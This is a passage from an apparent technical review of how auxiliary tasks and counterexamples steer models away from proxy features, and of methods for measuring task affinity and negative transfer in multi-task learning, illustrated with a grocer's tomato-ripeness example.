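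The test that separated the proxy from the intended rule was HANS for MNLI and PAWS-QQP for QQP. HANS contains inference pairs with high word overlap. PAWS-QQP contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?", which use the same words but differ in meaning. When QQP was the target, the auxiliary data were MNLI, SNLI (a similar inference dataset) and HANS. When MNLI was the target, they were SNLI, QQP and PAWS. All the tasks shared one pretrained network, but each dataset had its own output layer.

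| Model and separating test | Target task alone (% correct) | With auxiliary tasks (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT on HANS | 62.5 | 68.2 |
| RoBERTa on HANS | 74.1 | 72.8 |
| BERT on PAWS-QQP | 36.1 | 45.9 |
| RoBERTa on PAWS-QQP | 42.6 | 51.7 |

Ordinary held-out accuracy changed by one point or less in every case. The auxiliary tasks helped both models on PAWS-QQP but only BERT on HANS, and RoBERTa's small drop on HANS was within the variation between runs. Even the improved PAWS-QQP scores are poor, and BERT's was still below the roughly 50 percent that random guessing would get.

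### Where the improvement came from

Both training sets contained counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut. QQP had a few pairs with the same words and different meanings, and MNLI had 727 pairs with complete overlap in which the second sentence did not follow from the first. To see which counterexamples mattered, Tu and colleagues retrained BERT on QQP and its auxiliary tasks after removing them from one dataset at a time. As a control, they removed equal numbers of random examples instead.

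| Removed before training | PAWS-QQP (% correct) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9 | – |
| 228 counterexamples from QQP (target) | 38.2 | −7.7 |
| 228 random examples from QQP | 44.3 | −1.6 |
| 727 counterexamples from MNLI (auxiliary) | 44.3 | −1.6 |
| 727 random examples from MNLI | 45.0 | −0.9 |

The 228 pairs made up only about 0.06 percent of QQP, but removing them eliminated most of the benefit. The counterexamples in MNLI had little effect. Removing all of HANS, which was built to contradict the overlap shortcut, lowered performance by 0.6 points, compared with 3.6 points for removing all of MNLI.

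Tu and colleagues conclude that the auxiliary tasks helped BERT learn more from counterexamples already in the target data, but did not enable it to extrapolate to patterns missing from those data. The HANS results fit this explanation. In about 85 percent of the counterexamples in MNLI, the second sentence reuses words from the first without copying a continuous stretch of it. BERT's accuracy rose from 75.8 to 89.5 percent on the part of HANS that tests this type, and by less than three points on the other two parts.

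However, BERT's single-task score of 36.1 came from training with the 228 counterexamples, while its multi-task score of 38.2 came from training without them. A single-task model trained without them might have scored well below 36.1, in which case the auxiliary tasks would have added more than two points. The table shows that target counterexamples mattered a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that auxiliary tasks do nothing without them.

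Some counterexamples are harder to learn from than others. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 HANS examples, accuracy quickly reached 100 percent. With as many PAWS examples, the models had trouble reaching 90 percent, probably because the sentences are longer and more complex. Counterexamples also take longer to learn from than ordinary examples. BERT's accuracy on ordinary tests levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on tests where the proxy and the intended rule disagree kept rising until about the tenth.

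### Why copying worked without counterexamples

Auxiliary tasks do not always need target counterexamples. In the question-formation experiments, copying center-embedded sentences led most models to the intended rule without any.

The content of the auxiliary data probably explains part of the difference. Those sentences gave practice at the distinction the question data left open, while general practice at comparing sentences is less specific. But this can't be the whole explanation, because HANS was very specific and barely helped on PAWS-QQP. The output layers may also matter. Tu and colleagues gave each dataset its own output layer, so BERT could learn to stop relying on word overlap in one task and still rely on it in another. The copying models used the same output layer for everything. Nobody has tested this explanation on these tasks.

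The toy model suggests how both results could be true. Raising g₁ from 1 to 1.5 was not enough to change any answer. But it cut the weight that a network relying on texture alone needs, 1/g₁, by a third, from 1 to 0.67, so counterexamples don't have to change the network as much. On this view, the auxiliary tasks gave BERT a small increase of this kind, while copying gave the grammar models one large enough to work without counterexamples.

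Lovering and colleagues had earlier found something similar. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), they could predict how much a feature influenced a model's decisions from how easily the feature could be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contained. More of one should partly make up for less of the other, which also fits the results of Warstadt and colleagues. Developers may therefore be able to teach a model the intended rule by combining a few counterexamples with a good auxiliary task, even when neither would be enough alone.

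### When data can identify the intended feature

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) defines the intended feature as the one whose relationship with the label stays the same across situations, and a spurious feature as one whose relationship with the label varies. It proves that a learner cannot tell the two apart using only inputs and labels pooled from several situations.

Their proof starts from an example that also works for tomatoes. Suppose the grocer pools photographs from two equally large warehouses. Overall, texture matches ripeness in 75 percent of photographs and colour in 85 percent. Two explanations fit:

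| | Texture matches ripeness | Colour matches ripeness |
|---|---|---|
| Texture is the stable feature | 75% in both warehouses | 80% in one, 90% in the other |
| Colour is the stable feature | 80% in one, 70% in the other | 85% in both warehouses |

If each feature errs independently of the other, both explanations produce the same pooled data, however many photographs the grocer collects. Texture and colour disagree in 32.5 percent of the photographs. The label matches colour in 21.25 percent of all photographs and texture in 11.25 percent, so each rule has many counterexamples, but they don't show which explanation is correct. They could do so only if the intended rule reliably got them right.

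Extra information about each example can resolve this. Here it could be the warehouse's name. Lin and colleagues sort the examples into groups using such information and penalise a feature if separate predictors for each group beat a single shared one. Write H(Y | X) for the smallest average loss with which one can predict the label Y from X. Their method needs two conditions:

1. H(Y | intended feature, group) = H(Y | intended feature), for every grouping that the extra information allows.
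2. H(Y | spurious feature) − H(Y | spurious feature, group) > 0, for each spurious feature and at least one grouping.

The first condition means that knowing the group doesn't improve predictions once the intended feature is known, and the second means that it does improve predictions made from each spurious feature. If texture is the stable feature, its loss is 0.811 bits whether or not the learner knows the warehouse. Colour's loss falls from 0.610 bits to 0.595 when the learner knows the warehouse, which identifies colour as spurious. Under some further technical assumptions, the two conditions guarantee that the method selects exactly the intended features. The method can fail if either condition is violated.

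The conditions rule out some obvious choices of extra information. A price tag that staff wrote after checking each tomato would violate the first condition, because it would predict ripeness directly, even for someone who knew the texture. Lin and colleagues saw something similar when classifying land cover from satellite data. Using climate records, which themselves help predict land cover, gave 62.5 percent accuracy on a new continent, compared with 66.1 percent for location and 58.3 percent for ordinary training.

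Extra annotations can help even if none of them directly labels the proxy. In another experiment, models had to recognise smiling faces in photographs where smiling was correlated with gender. Ordinary training scored 47.6 percent in the worst test condition. The new method scored about the same with one extra annotation, such as whether the person looked young, but 63.5 percent with four and 67.3 percent with seven. A different method that used each person's gender label reached 75.0 percent. The new method's improvement came with a drop in accuracy on the training data, from 91 to 83 percent.

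These results show what information is sufficient, but the method uses it to group examples and does not train on a second task. *In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies something closer to an auxiliary task. In its linear model, the input determines a few hidden features, which help determine both the label and some extra information. Learning to predict the extra information first never increases expected error on new data, however the inputs change, whereas using the same information as an input can increase it. But the theorem assumes enough varied labelled data to determine a linear rule apart from noise. The auxiliary task reduces the error in estimating that rule, and does not have to choose between rules that fit equally well.

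Including unlabelled examples from the new setting in the auxiliary data was crucial in their experiments. Similarly, in the 2023 CoinRun replication, an agent that kept learning on levels where the coin had been moved learned to go for the coin, even though it received no reward information there. Situations in which the rules disagree may therefore be useful even when nobody supplies the right answer, but a learner still needs some reason to prefer one rule to the other.

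Auxiliary tasks can also create new proxies. In *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained networks to read two handwritten digits side by side, with one task for each digit. The two answers were correlated, but the correlation later changed. Training on both tasks together lowered validation accuracy to 84.6 percent, from 87.4 percent when each was trained separately, because the network had learned to use pixels from the left digit when reading the right one. In the grocer's case, if firm tomatoes happened to be unripe in the warehouse, firmness could become a proxy. However, *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (2023) shows that when features matter for some tasks and are spurious in others, a learner that models this explicitly can recover the individual features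 more precisely.

### Tests on newer language models

Larger models still learn proxies from data without counterexamples. In one experiment, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filtered restaurant reviews so that positive ones always mentioned ambiance and negative ones never did. The model learned to predict that a review was positive whenever it mentioned ambiance. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that such correlations in training text lead language models to make confident factual errors, which persist as models get larger.

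The share of misleading data still affects accuracy, though sometimes only modestly. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained Llama 3 models on pairs of better and worse responses. On one instruction-following task, raising the share of data with a misleading pattern from 10 to 90 percent reduced accuracy from 42.4 to 38.2 percent in the largest model (70 billion parameters) and from 37.4 to 35.8 percent in the smallest (3 billion).

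Counterexamples can introduce a new proxy. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned a model on questions that began with a false premise. The model was supposed to combine the premise with what it already knew, but it quickly learned to repeat whatever name the premise contained. Mixing the same kind of data into pretraining worked much better. The grocer could have the same problem if all the photographs of ripe green tomatoes came from one camera and the model learned to recognise the camera.

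All of this is easier if the developer knows what the proxy is, and language models can now help find it. *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model read batches of unlabelled training examples and suggest surface patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task. The model writes each suggestion as short code that checks an example for the pattern, so a developer could use it to search for counterexamples. Once the proxy is known, retraining may not be necessary. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) have a second model rewrite each input with the shortcut changed, then average the main model's answers. This works nearly as well as fine-tuning on balanced data. But the best weights for the average depend on the original training data, and in general nobody can work them out from the trained model and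 unlabelled examples alone.

The most encouraging evidence on unknown proxies comes from models that answer questions about images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that even leading models often relied on misleading cues. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples reduced their reliance on cues that the examples did not cover, so counterexamples to some proxies can apparently protect against others. The fine-tuning also lowered the models' overall performance.

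## Measuring which tasks help each other

In the experiments on grammar and word overlap, researchers chose auxiliary tasks by reasoning about what each one would teach. That reasoning can fail, as the phrase-bracketing task showed, and a developer with dozens of candidate datasets needs a quicker method. Researchers in multi-task learning try to measure task affinity, which is how much training on one task helps or harms performance on another. They want to improve performance rather than change which rule a model learns, but a developer who wants to steer a model might well start with their methods.

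### The task-grouping problem

A self-driving car may have a few tens of milliseconds to find pedestrians, judge distances and predict where things will move. A single network for all these tasks is fast, but it may perform some of them worse than a network trained on that task alone. Researchers call this negative transfer. Separate networks avoid it but need more computation. Task grouping is the problem of dividing tasks among a few networks to get the best overall performance within a compute budget.

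Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, define it as choosing a set of networks to

minimise Σₜ minₘ L(m, t), subject to Σₘ cₘ ≤ b

Here t runs over the tasks and m over the chosen networks. L(m, t) is network m's loss on task t, cₘ is the compute needed to run network m, and b is the total compute budget. The inner minimum assigns each task to the network with the lowest loss on it. A network can therefore train on a task that another network will perform at inference, and that task is then purely auxiliary for the first network.

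Training a network on every combination of tasks to find the best set quickly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. There are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of n tasks, which is 31 for five tasks, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. The number of ways to split tasks into separate groups grows even faster. Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2023), in *Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction*, put it at 3.57 × 10³⁷ for a dataset with 42 tasks. Checking one split per nanosecond would take over 10²¹ years.

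### Training every combination of five tasks

Standley and colleagues had only five tasks, so they could train on all 31 combinations. They used Taskonomy, a dataset of about four million images of building interiors. The tasks were to label the objects in an image (segmentation), estimate depth, estimate which way each surface faces (surface normals), find distinctive points (keypoints) and find edges. They repeated the experiment with a larger network, with about 5 percent of the images, and with a different set of five tasks.

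For some tasks, the table compares the performance of a network trained on the task and a partner task with that of a network trained on the task alone. The single-task networks were half the size, so that two of them used as much compute as one shared network.

| Task measured | Partner | Small network, 3.9 million images | Large network, 3.9 million images | Large network, 200,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
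| Segmentation | Normals | +8.5% | +10.8% | +8.3% |
| Normals | Segmentation | −11.3% | −2.8% | −6.0% |
| Edges | Segmentation | −34.6% | +27.8% | −21.9% |
| Keypoints | Normals | +1.4% | +89.0% | −1.4% |

The first two rows concern the same pair of tasks. Training them together helped segmentation and hurt normals, so a single number for the pair would not show a developer which task benefits. Across the four experiments, training with normals improved the other task in 15 of 16 pairings, but the normals task itself usually did worse.

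The effects also depended on the network and the amount of data. Segmentation was a bad task to train alongside edge detection in the small network but a good one in the large network. Across all pairs, the results for the two networks were almost uncorrelated (0.08). In the large network, most tasks did worse when trained with another task if there were few images, contrary to the common belief that extra tasks help most when data are scarce.

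Similarity between tasks did not reliably predict whether they helped each other. Depth and normals both describe three-dimensional shape, yet in the small network they did slightly worse, on average, when trained together than when trained separately. Earlier work on the same dataset had found that these two tasks transferred especially well when a network learned one and then the other. Standley and colleagues found no correlation in any of their experiments between how well tasks transferred in sequence and how well they trained together. Affinity measured in joint training may therefore be a poor predictor of how an auxiliary task will work in an earlier stage, such as midtraining.

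They also tried two shortcuts. First, they trained every candidate network on a fifth of the data, chose the best set, and trained only those networks fully. Early and final losses had a correlation of 0.49, and this cut the computation needed for training about twentyfold. Second, they trained only pairs of tasks and averaged the results to predict losses for larger groups. If depth had a loss of 0.10 when trained with edges and 0.14 with normals, its predicted loss when trained with both would be 0.12. This usually chose groups about as good as the best ones, but with five tasks it reduced training by only 45 percent. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of tasks, so the amount of training rises quickly.

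### Scoring affinity during one training run

Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a way to estimate all the affinities from a single run. They train one network on every task. Its tasks share most of the parameters, and each also has a few of its own. At regular intervals, the procedure is:

1. Take a batch of examples and record each task's loss.
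2. Make a trial update to the shared parameters, using only task i's loss.
3. Measure task j's loss again on the same batch, leaving j's own parameters unchanged.
4. Calculate the score, undo the trial update, and repeat for the other tasks before continuing with normal training.

The score is:

Z(i → j) = 1 − (loss of j after a shared update from i) / (loss of j before it)

Suppose the grocer's network learns ripeness and firmness together. A trial update from firmness lowers the ripeness loss from 0.50 to 0.48, so Z(firmness → ripeness) = 1 − 0.48/0.50 = +0.04. The positive score means that firmness helps ripeness. An update from ripeness raises the firmness loss from 0.80 to 0.82, so Z(ripeness → firmness) = 1 − 0.82/0.80 = −0.025, which means that ripeness slightly harms firmness. Using a ratio makes the scores comparable between tasks whose losses are on different scales.

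The score captures such one-way effects less well than it may seem to. With plain gradient descent and small updates,

Z(i → j) ≈ η (gᵢ · gⱼ) / Lⱼ

where η is the size of the step, gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the shared parameters, and Lⱼ is task j's loss. The product gᵢ · gⱼ is the same in both directions, so both scores should have the same sign. Opposite signs, as in the grocer's example, appear only if the steps are large enough for the curvature of the losses to matter.

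Affinities also change during training. At the start, all the tasks tend to help one another, perhaps because the network is learning features they can all use. Fifty and colleagues therefore average each affinity over the whole run. They tested how often affinities need to be measured, using nine facial attributes from CelebA, a dataset of faces, as the tasks. Measuring every tenth step led to groups as good as measuring every step, and made the run about three times faster. Using measurements from only the first quarter of training led to worse groups.

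In a larger group, each task's score is the average of the pairwise scores onto it from the other tasks. If a third task, such as estimating weight, had a score of −0.01 onto ripeness, ripeness would score (0.04 − 0.01)/2 = 0.015 in the group of three. A search then finds the groups with the highest total score over all the tasks.

On CelebA, this method found better groups than averaging results from trained pairs did, and it found them 22 times faster. On Taskonomy, its groups gave a total test loss 10.0 percent lower than one network for all the tasks, and 1.5 percent lower than a separate network for each task. Training all the pairs found a better way to divide the tasks among three networks, but it took 2,008 more GPU-hours, which would have cost about $6,100 to rent. Comparing the directions of the tasks' gradients produced equally good groups on Taskonomy but took somewhat more compute.

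The evidence that the score identifies the best partner for a given task is weaker. For each of nine CelebA attributes, Fifty and colleagues compared the highest-scoring partner with the partner that was actually best. The resulting accuracies had a correlation of 0.93, but this falls to about 0.63 without one attribute that had an unusually large gain. The highest-scoring partner was the best one for two attributes, no better than a random choice for another, and the worst one for another.

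The best task groups could also change with the training settings. Fifty and colleagues trained models on all 511 combinations of the nine attributes under three settings. Under the original settings, the groups that were best with a doubled learning rate were 1.2 to 3.2 percent less accurate than the best groups.

### Comparing scores with real gains

In *It's a Match!* (2023), Azorin, Gallo and colleagues tested six affinity scores on the same five Taskonomy tasks, using about 726,000 images. They trained a network on each task alone and on each of the ten pairs, which gave them 20 measured gains to predict, one for each task with each partner.

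They set three tests for a score. The hardest is whether it correlates with the real gain, the next is whether it ranks a task's possible partners in the right order, and the easiest is whether it identifies the best partner.

| Score | What it measures | Correlation with gain, all pairs | Average rank correlation | Best partners found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomical distance | Distance between the tasks in an existing tree of task types | 0.08 | 0.20 | 2 of 5 |
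| Input attribution similarity | Whether single-task networks rely on the same parts of an image | 0.08 | 0.27 | 1 of 5 |
| Representation similarity | Whether single-task networks represent the same images as alike or different | −0.15 | 0.20 | 1 of 5 |
| Label injection | How much a network improves if it also receives the other task's correct answer | 0.47 | 0.47 | 4 of 5 |
| Gradient similarity | Whether the tasks' gradients point the same way | −0.08 | 0.40 | 1 of 5 |
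| Gradient transference | The look-ahead score of Fifty and colleagues | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0 of 5 |

Five of the six scores were useless for predicting gains across all pairs. Some had correlations as high as 0.99 on individual tasks, but each of those correlations is based on only four partners. For edges, every score except label injection ranked keypoints as the best partner, but training with keypoints made performance on edges 8.7 percent worse, while training with normals made it 78.1 percent better.

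One-way effects may be part of the problem. In four of the ten pairs, joint training helped one task and hurt the other. The look-ahead score was positive in both directions for all four, as one would expect if the scores for the two directions nearly always have the same sign.

Label injection did best, but it takes as much compute as measuring the real gains. It requires a network for each task alone and another for each ordered pair, or n² half-size networks in all. Measuring the gains also requires n single-task networks, plus a full-size network for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A developer interested only in pairs could therefore train them and measure the gains instead.

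These results come from five vision tasks and one kind of network. The benchmark is also not an exact test of Fifty and colleagues' method. They calculated the look-ahead score every ten steps in one network trained on all the tasks, whereas Azorin and colleagues calculated it once per pass through the data in networks trained on pairs. Still, scores taken while a pair was training together did not predict how that same training would turn out, which is a bad sign for the method.

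### Learning to predict the gains

Since no simple score works reliably, researchers have trained models to predict gains from several kinds of evidence. Ayman and colleagues (2023) used four datasets with between 29 and 139 tasks, such as predicting exam results at different schools. They trained every pair of tasks together, 9,591 pairs in the largest dataset, and looked for features that predicted the gain. Useful features included the distance between the two tasks' examples and the shape of each task's learning curve when trained alone. The look-ahead score correlated strongly with gains on two datasets but was not generally useful for predicting them.

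Larger groups were harder to predict. A model given the average gain across a group's pairs explained 43 percent of the variation between groups on a dataset about molecules, 22 percent on one about Parkinson's patients, 9 percent on the one about schools and 2 percent on one about landmines.

Even a weak predictor can save time, however, if it is used only to filter out bad groupings. Ayman and colleagues started with random groups and repeatedly moved one task to a different group. They trained the new groups if the predictor predicted an improvement, and otherwise only with a small probability. On the school data, this reduced total error to 78.7, compared with 86.5 for separate networks and 116.3 for a single network trained on all 139 schools.

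The same team later combined the two approaches in *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka, 2026). Their method, ETAP, starts with a score much like η (gᵢ · gⱼ) / Lⱼ. Ordinary training already calculates these gradients, so ETAP needs no trial updates. The team then trains five or ten groups, fits a curve that converts scores into gains, and adds a correction for the particular tasks in each group. They compare ETAP with the look-ahead score and with MTGNet, an earlier predictor that learns only from trained groups.

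| Correlation with real gains of groups | Facial attributes | Temperature series | Molecules | Transit ridership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead score | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| MTGNet, after training 10 groups | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| ETAP, after training 10 groups | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

ETAP predicts much better than the look-ahead score, but the groups it chooses are only slightly better. With four groups of facial attributes, ETAP's total error was 49.4, compared with 49.9 for the look-ahead score and 48.4 for the best possible groups. With two groups, the look-ahead score did slightly better than ETAP. Many groupings are apparently about equally good, so a poor predictor can still find a decent one. But a poor predictor is less useful to a developer who needs to know what one particular auxiliary task will do.

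### Affinity between language-model datasets

Tasks also conflict when fine-tuning language models. In *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each of ten language-understanding datasets and on all 45 pairs of them. When they updated all the model's parameters, 20 pairs did worse than separate training. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters called an adapter, 27 did worse. With a version of LoRA that also compresses the base model, 33 did worse.

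To estimate affinities without all this training, they use the fact that an adapter barely changes the model. The fine-tuned parameters stayed within about 0.2 percent of the original ones, so a straight-line approximation works well:

output after fine-tuning ≈ original output + gradient · (change in parameters)

Li and colleagues calculate the gradient once for every training example, then replace each fine-tuning run with a small regression that takes seconds on an ordinary processor. They use this regression to estimate performance for 200 random sets of three datasets. The affinity of dataset j for dataset i is the average estimated performance on i across the sets that contain both.

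The estimates were within 5 percent of the real performance and took 105 times less computation, but their correlation with the real performance was at most 0.6. Both can be true because performance may not vary much from one set of datasets to another. If accuracy is around 85 percent, a 5 percent error is about four points, which could easily be larger than the difference between a good partner and a bad one.

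The resulting groups were still useful. Training one adapter per group and combining them gave an average accuracy of 88.6 percent, compared with 78.6 percent for a single adapter trained on everything. Groups chosen with the look-ahead score reached 88.1 percent but required about nine times as much computation.

Other papers have extended this approach. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) uses a similar approximation to fit a model that predicts performance from which tasks were included in training. It reports approximation errors within 2 percent and also tests the approximation on language models with up to 34 billion parameters. *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) groups reinforcement-learning objectives by their estimated affinity.

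Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026), in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, worked with 309 instruction-tuning tasks, which form 47,586 pairs. They fine-tuned a model on each task alone, then checked how well it predicted the correct responses for every other task. For tasks i and j, the affinity is:

S(i, j) = ½ [average of log(Pᵢ/Pⱼ) on j's examples + average of log(Pⱼ/Pᵢ) on i's examples]

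Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities that the models trained on i and j give to the correct response. Suppose i's model always gives j's correct responses half the probability that j's own model does, and j's model always gives i's correct responses 80 percent of the probability that i's own model does. The affinity is then ½ (log 0.5 + log 0.8), or about −0.46. The score is closer to zero or above it when each model predicts the other task's correct responses about as well as that task's own model, or better.

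Chanda and colleagues turn these scores into a training mixture by choosing shares pᵢ that maximise

β Σᵢ Sᵢ pᵢ − (λ/2) Σᵢⱼ S(i, j) pᵢ pⱼ

Sᵢ is the sum of task i's affinities, and β and λ set the strength of the two terms. The first term favours tasks that are related to many others, and the second discourages allocating the budget to several tasks that teach the same thing. Without a mathematical correction, the whole budget would go to one task. Depending on the size of that correction, between 67 and 206 tasks remained in the mixture.

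Chanda and colleagues calculated one mixture from Qwen2-7B and used it to fine-tune three models with two sizes of training set. The mixture scored best in 32 of 36 comparisons on tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Its average lead over the next-best method was between 1.2 and 1.5 points on two older models, and 5.6 points on Qwen3.5-9B with the larger training set. So a mixture chosen with one model can work for others, even though Standley and colleagues found that individual affinities changed with the size of the network. But these tests do not show that the individual affinities were right. S(i, j) is also the same in both directions, so it cannot represent a task that helps another without being helped in return. Chanda and colleagues left tests of safety to future work.

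### Searching for auxiliary objectives

Developers can also generate new auxiliary tasks instead of choosing among existing ones. *AANG* (Dery, Michel and colleagues, 2022) describes many training objectives for language models as combinations of four choices: which text to use, how to alter it, which surrounding words the model can use, and what it must predict. BERT, for example, learns to restore hidden words using the context on both sides, while GPT models predict the next word from the words before it. Combining the choices in new ways produces new objectives. Four options for each choice would give 256 combinations.

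Their method trains on the target task and many of these objectives at once, adjusting the objectives' weights to suit the target task. On five language tasks, it improved on ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa by an average of 4.2 percent. One of the most useful objectives was a new combination that altered text as BERT does but let the model look only at earlier words, as GPT does.

Dery and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse the model does on new target examples than on its training examples. The bound shrinks with more auxiliary data and with a smaller Δ, the largest possible difference between the gradients of the auxiliary and target losses. They conclude that auxiliary objectives should resemble the target task.

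For steering, this advice can backfire. If the intended and proxy rules have the same target loss, a short calculation from the definition of Δ gives:

|L_auxiliary(intended) − L_auxiliary(proxy)| ≤ Δ × (distance between the two models' parameters)

The left side breaks the tie between the rules in the joint loss. As Δ approaches zero, the auxiliary task becomes a copy of the target task and is just as ambiguous. To be useful for steering, an auxiliary task has to differ from the target task in a way that breaks this tie.

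### Scoring a change of rule

The affinity scores have the same problem because they use the loss on ordinary data. A task that leads the grocer's network to use texture could therefore have the same score as one that leads it to use colour. Calculating the scores on held-out data would not help. Fifty and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between scores calculated on training data and on validation data, which they attributed to both sets coming from the same distribution.

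A score for steering would have to use a separating test. The grocer could set aside correctly labelled photographs of ripe green tomatoes and calculate:

Z_sep(i → ripeness) = 1 − (loss on these photographs after a shared update from i) / (loss on them before it)

If an update on the firmness task lowered this loss from 2.00 to 1.90, the score would be +0.05, even if the loss on warehouse photographs stayed the same and the ordinary score was therefore zero.

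The calculation is a small change to existing methods. *ChemOPD* (2026), which groups chemistry tasks for language models, uses one set of examples to calculate the update and a separate set to measure its effect. Both sets come from the ordinary fine-tuning data, but a developer could replace the second set with a separating test. The test examples must stay out of training, or they become counterexamples. The developer would also need new test examples to check the final model, because the first ones were used to choose the auxiliary task.

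A score based on a single update could still be misleading, as in the toy model with texture and colour. Suppose an auxiliary update raises g₁, the strength of texture, from 1 to 1.5. If the output layer stays fixed, as in the look-ahead score, the output for a ripe green tomato moves only from −0.60 to −0.50. The output for a ripe warehouse tomato overshoots from 1 to 1.1, which raises the ordinary loss, so the update looks harmful on the ordinary score. Once the output layer has relearned the warehouse photographs, the output for the green tomato reaches −0.28. It would be better to let the output layer adjust before measuring either loss.

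The loss on the separating test can also fall without the rule changing. A network that confidently rejects green tomatoes has a high loss on ripe green ones, and that loss would fall if the network became less confident about everything. Checking the loss on warehouse photographs would reveal this, because lower confidence would raise the loss there.

A score from early in one run could also miss that the rule may change late in training or differ between seeds, as with the grammar models. The straight-line approximations for language models have a related weakness because they assume that training changes the model only slightly. Li and colleagues tested theirs on ordinary accuracy, not on whether a model had adopted a different rule.

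To find out whether such a score works, researchers would need to repeat the benchmark of Azorin and colleagues with a separating test. They would train models with many different auxiliary tasks and check whether the score predicts which models learn the intended rule. Existing scores predict even ordinary performance poorly, so a developer with only a few candidate tasks would do better to train a model with each, using several seeds, and test the models directly.

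## When auxiliary training does harm

An auxiliary task can make a model worse at the target task. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ForkMerge*, measure its effect as a transfer gain:

TG(λ, A) = P(model trained on both tasks) − P(model trained on the target task alone)

P is performance on the target task, such as accuracy on held-out data. The first model is trained with method A, which gives the auxiliary task a weight of λ. Negative transfer means a gain below zero. For example, if the grocer's network sorts 90 percent of tomatoes correctly when trained on ripeness alone, but 87 percent when it also learns firmness, the gain is −3 points.

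### Weak and strong negative transfer

Jiang and colleagues distinguish two kinds:

- Weak: TG(λ, A) < 0 at the weight the developer is using.
- Strong: the maximum of TG(λ, A) over all λ > 0 is still below zero.

A better weight can cure the weak kind. If transfer is strongly negative, the developer has to drop the task or change the training method. The gains in this table are invented:

| Auxiliary task | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
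|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate firmness | +0.5 | +1.5 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| Read the crate label | −0.2 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −8.0 |

The firmness task does harm at λ = 1 but helps at 0.3, so its negative transfer is weak. The label-reading task hurts at every weight tried. A tiny weight usually has little effect either way.

Jiang and colleagues studied both weak and strong negative transfer on DomainNet, a dataset of about 600,000 images in 345 categories and six styles: photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics and quick drawings from an online game. They treated recognising objects in each style as a separate task. When they trained pairs of styles with equal weights, negative transfer occurred in 23 of the 30 combinations of target and auxiliary task. They used paintings as their example of the weak kind and quick drawings as their example of the strong kind.

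### Conflicting gradients

Researchers often attribute negative transfer to conflicting gradients. A task's gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises its loss fastest, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Two gradients conflict if the cosine of the angle between them is negative, because a small step against one gradient then raises the other task's loss.

In joint training, however, the model follows both gradients at once. After a small step of size η, the change in the target loss is roughly

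−η (|g_target|² + λ g_target · g_aux)

A negative cosine between the target and auxiliary gradients does not establish harm, even on the training data. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.5. With learning rate η and auxiliary weight λ = 1, the target loss still falls, by 0.5η instead of η. It would rise only if λ exceeded 2.

Gradient conflict is even less reliable for predicting performance on new data. Weight decay can conflict with the target task's gradient and still improve held-out accuracy by reducing overfitting, and an auxiliary task may do the same.

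To test this, Jiang and colleagues partly trained a network on paintings or quick drawings. From the same parameters, they then took single training steps on both tasks together, using different batches and task weights, and measured the change in held-out accuracy. That change did not correlate strongly with the cosine similarity between the two tasks' gradients, and negative transfer was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed. They saw a similar pattern when they replaced the auxiliary task with a penalty on large parameters.

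A single step can't show the effect of a conflict that lasts throughout training. In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) followed whole runs on CIFAR-100, a set of small images that they divided into 20 classification tasks. They trained a few target tasks alongside randomly chosen sets of the others. More conflict correlated with worse scores on several measures of training progress, but had almost no correlation with test accuracy. On the task of classifying kinds of fish, the set with the most conflict gave the highest accuracy.

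Mueller and colleagues also found that gains and drops in accuracy appeared within a few passes through the data. By then, models trained on one task already differed in test accuracy from models trained on several, even at the same training loss. The harm therefore cannot simply come from the target task getting stuck at a high loss.

### A shift in the training data

Jiang and colleagues propose a different explanation. Joint training with weight λ resembles training on a mixture in which each example comes from the auxiliary data with probability λ/(1 + λ), which is a fifth at λ = 0.25 and half at λ = 1. The mixture may be closer to or further from the target task's test data than the original training set was.

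They measured this distance as one minus the model's average confidence in its top answer on the test images. For paintings, the distance first fell and then rose as λ increased, while the gain went from positive to negative. For quick drawings, the distance rose throughout and the gain was always negative.

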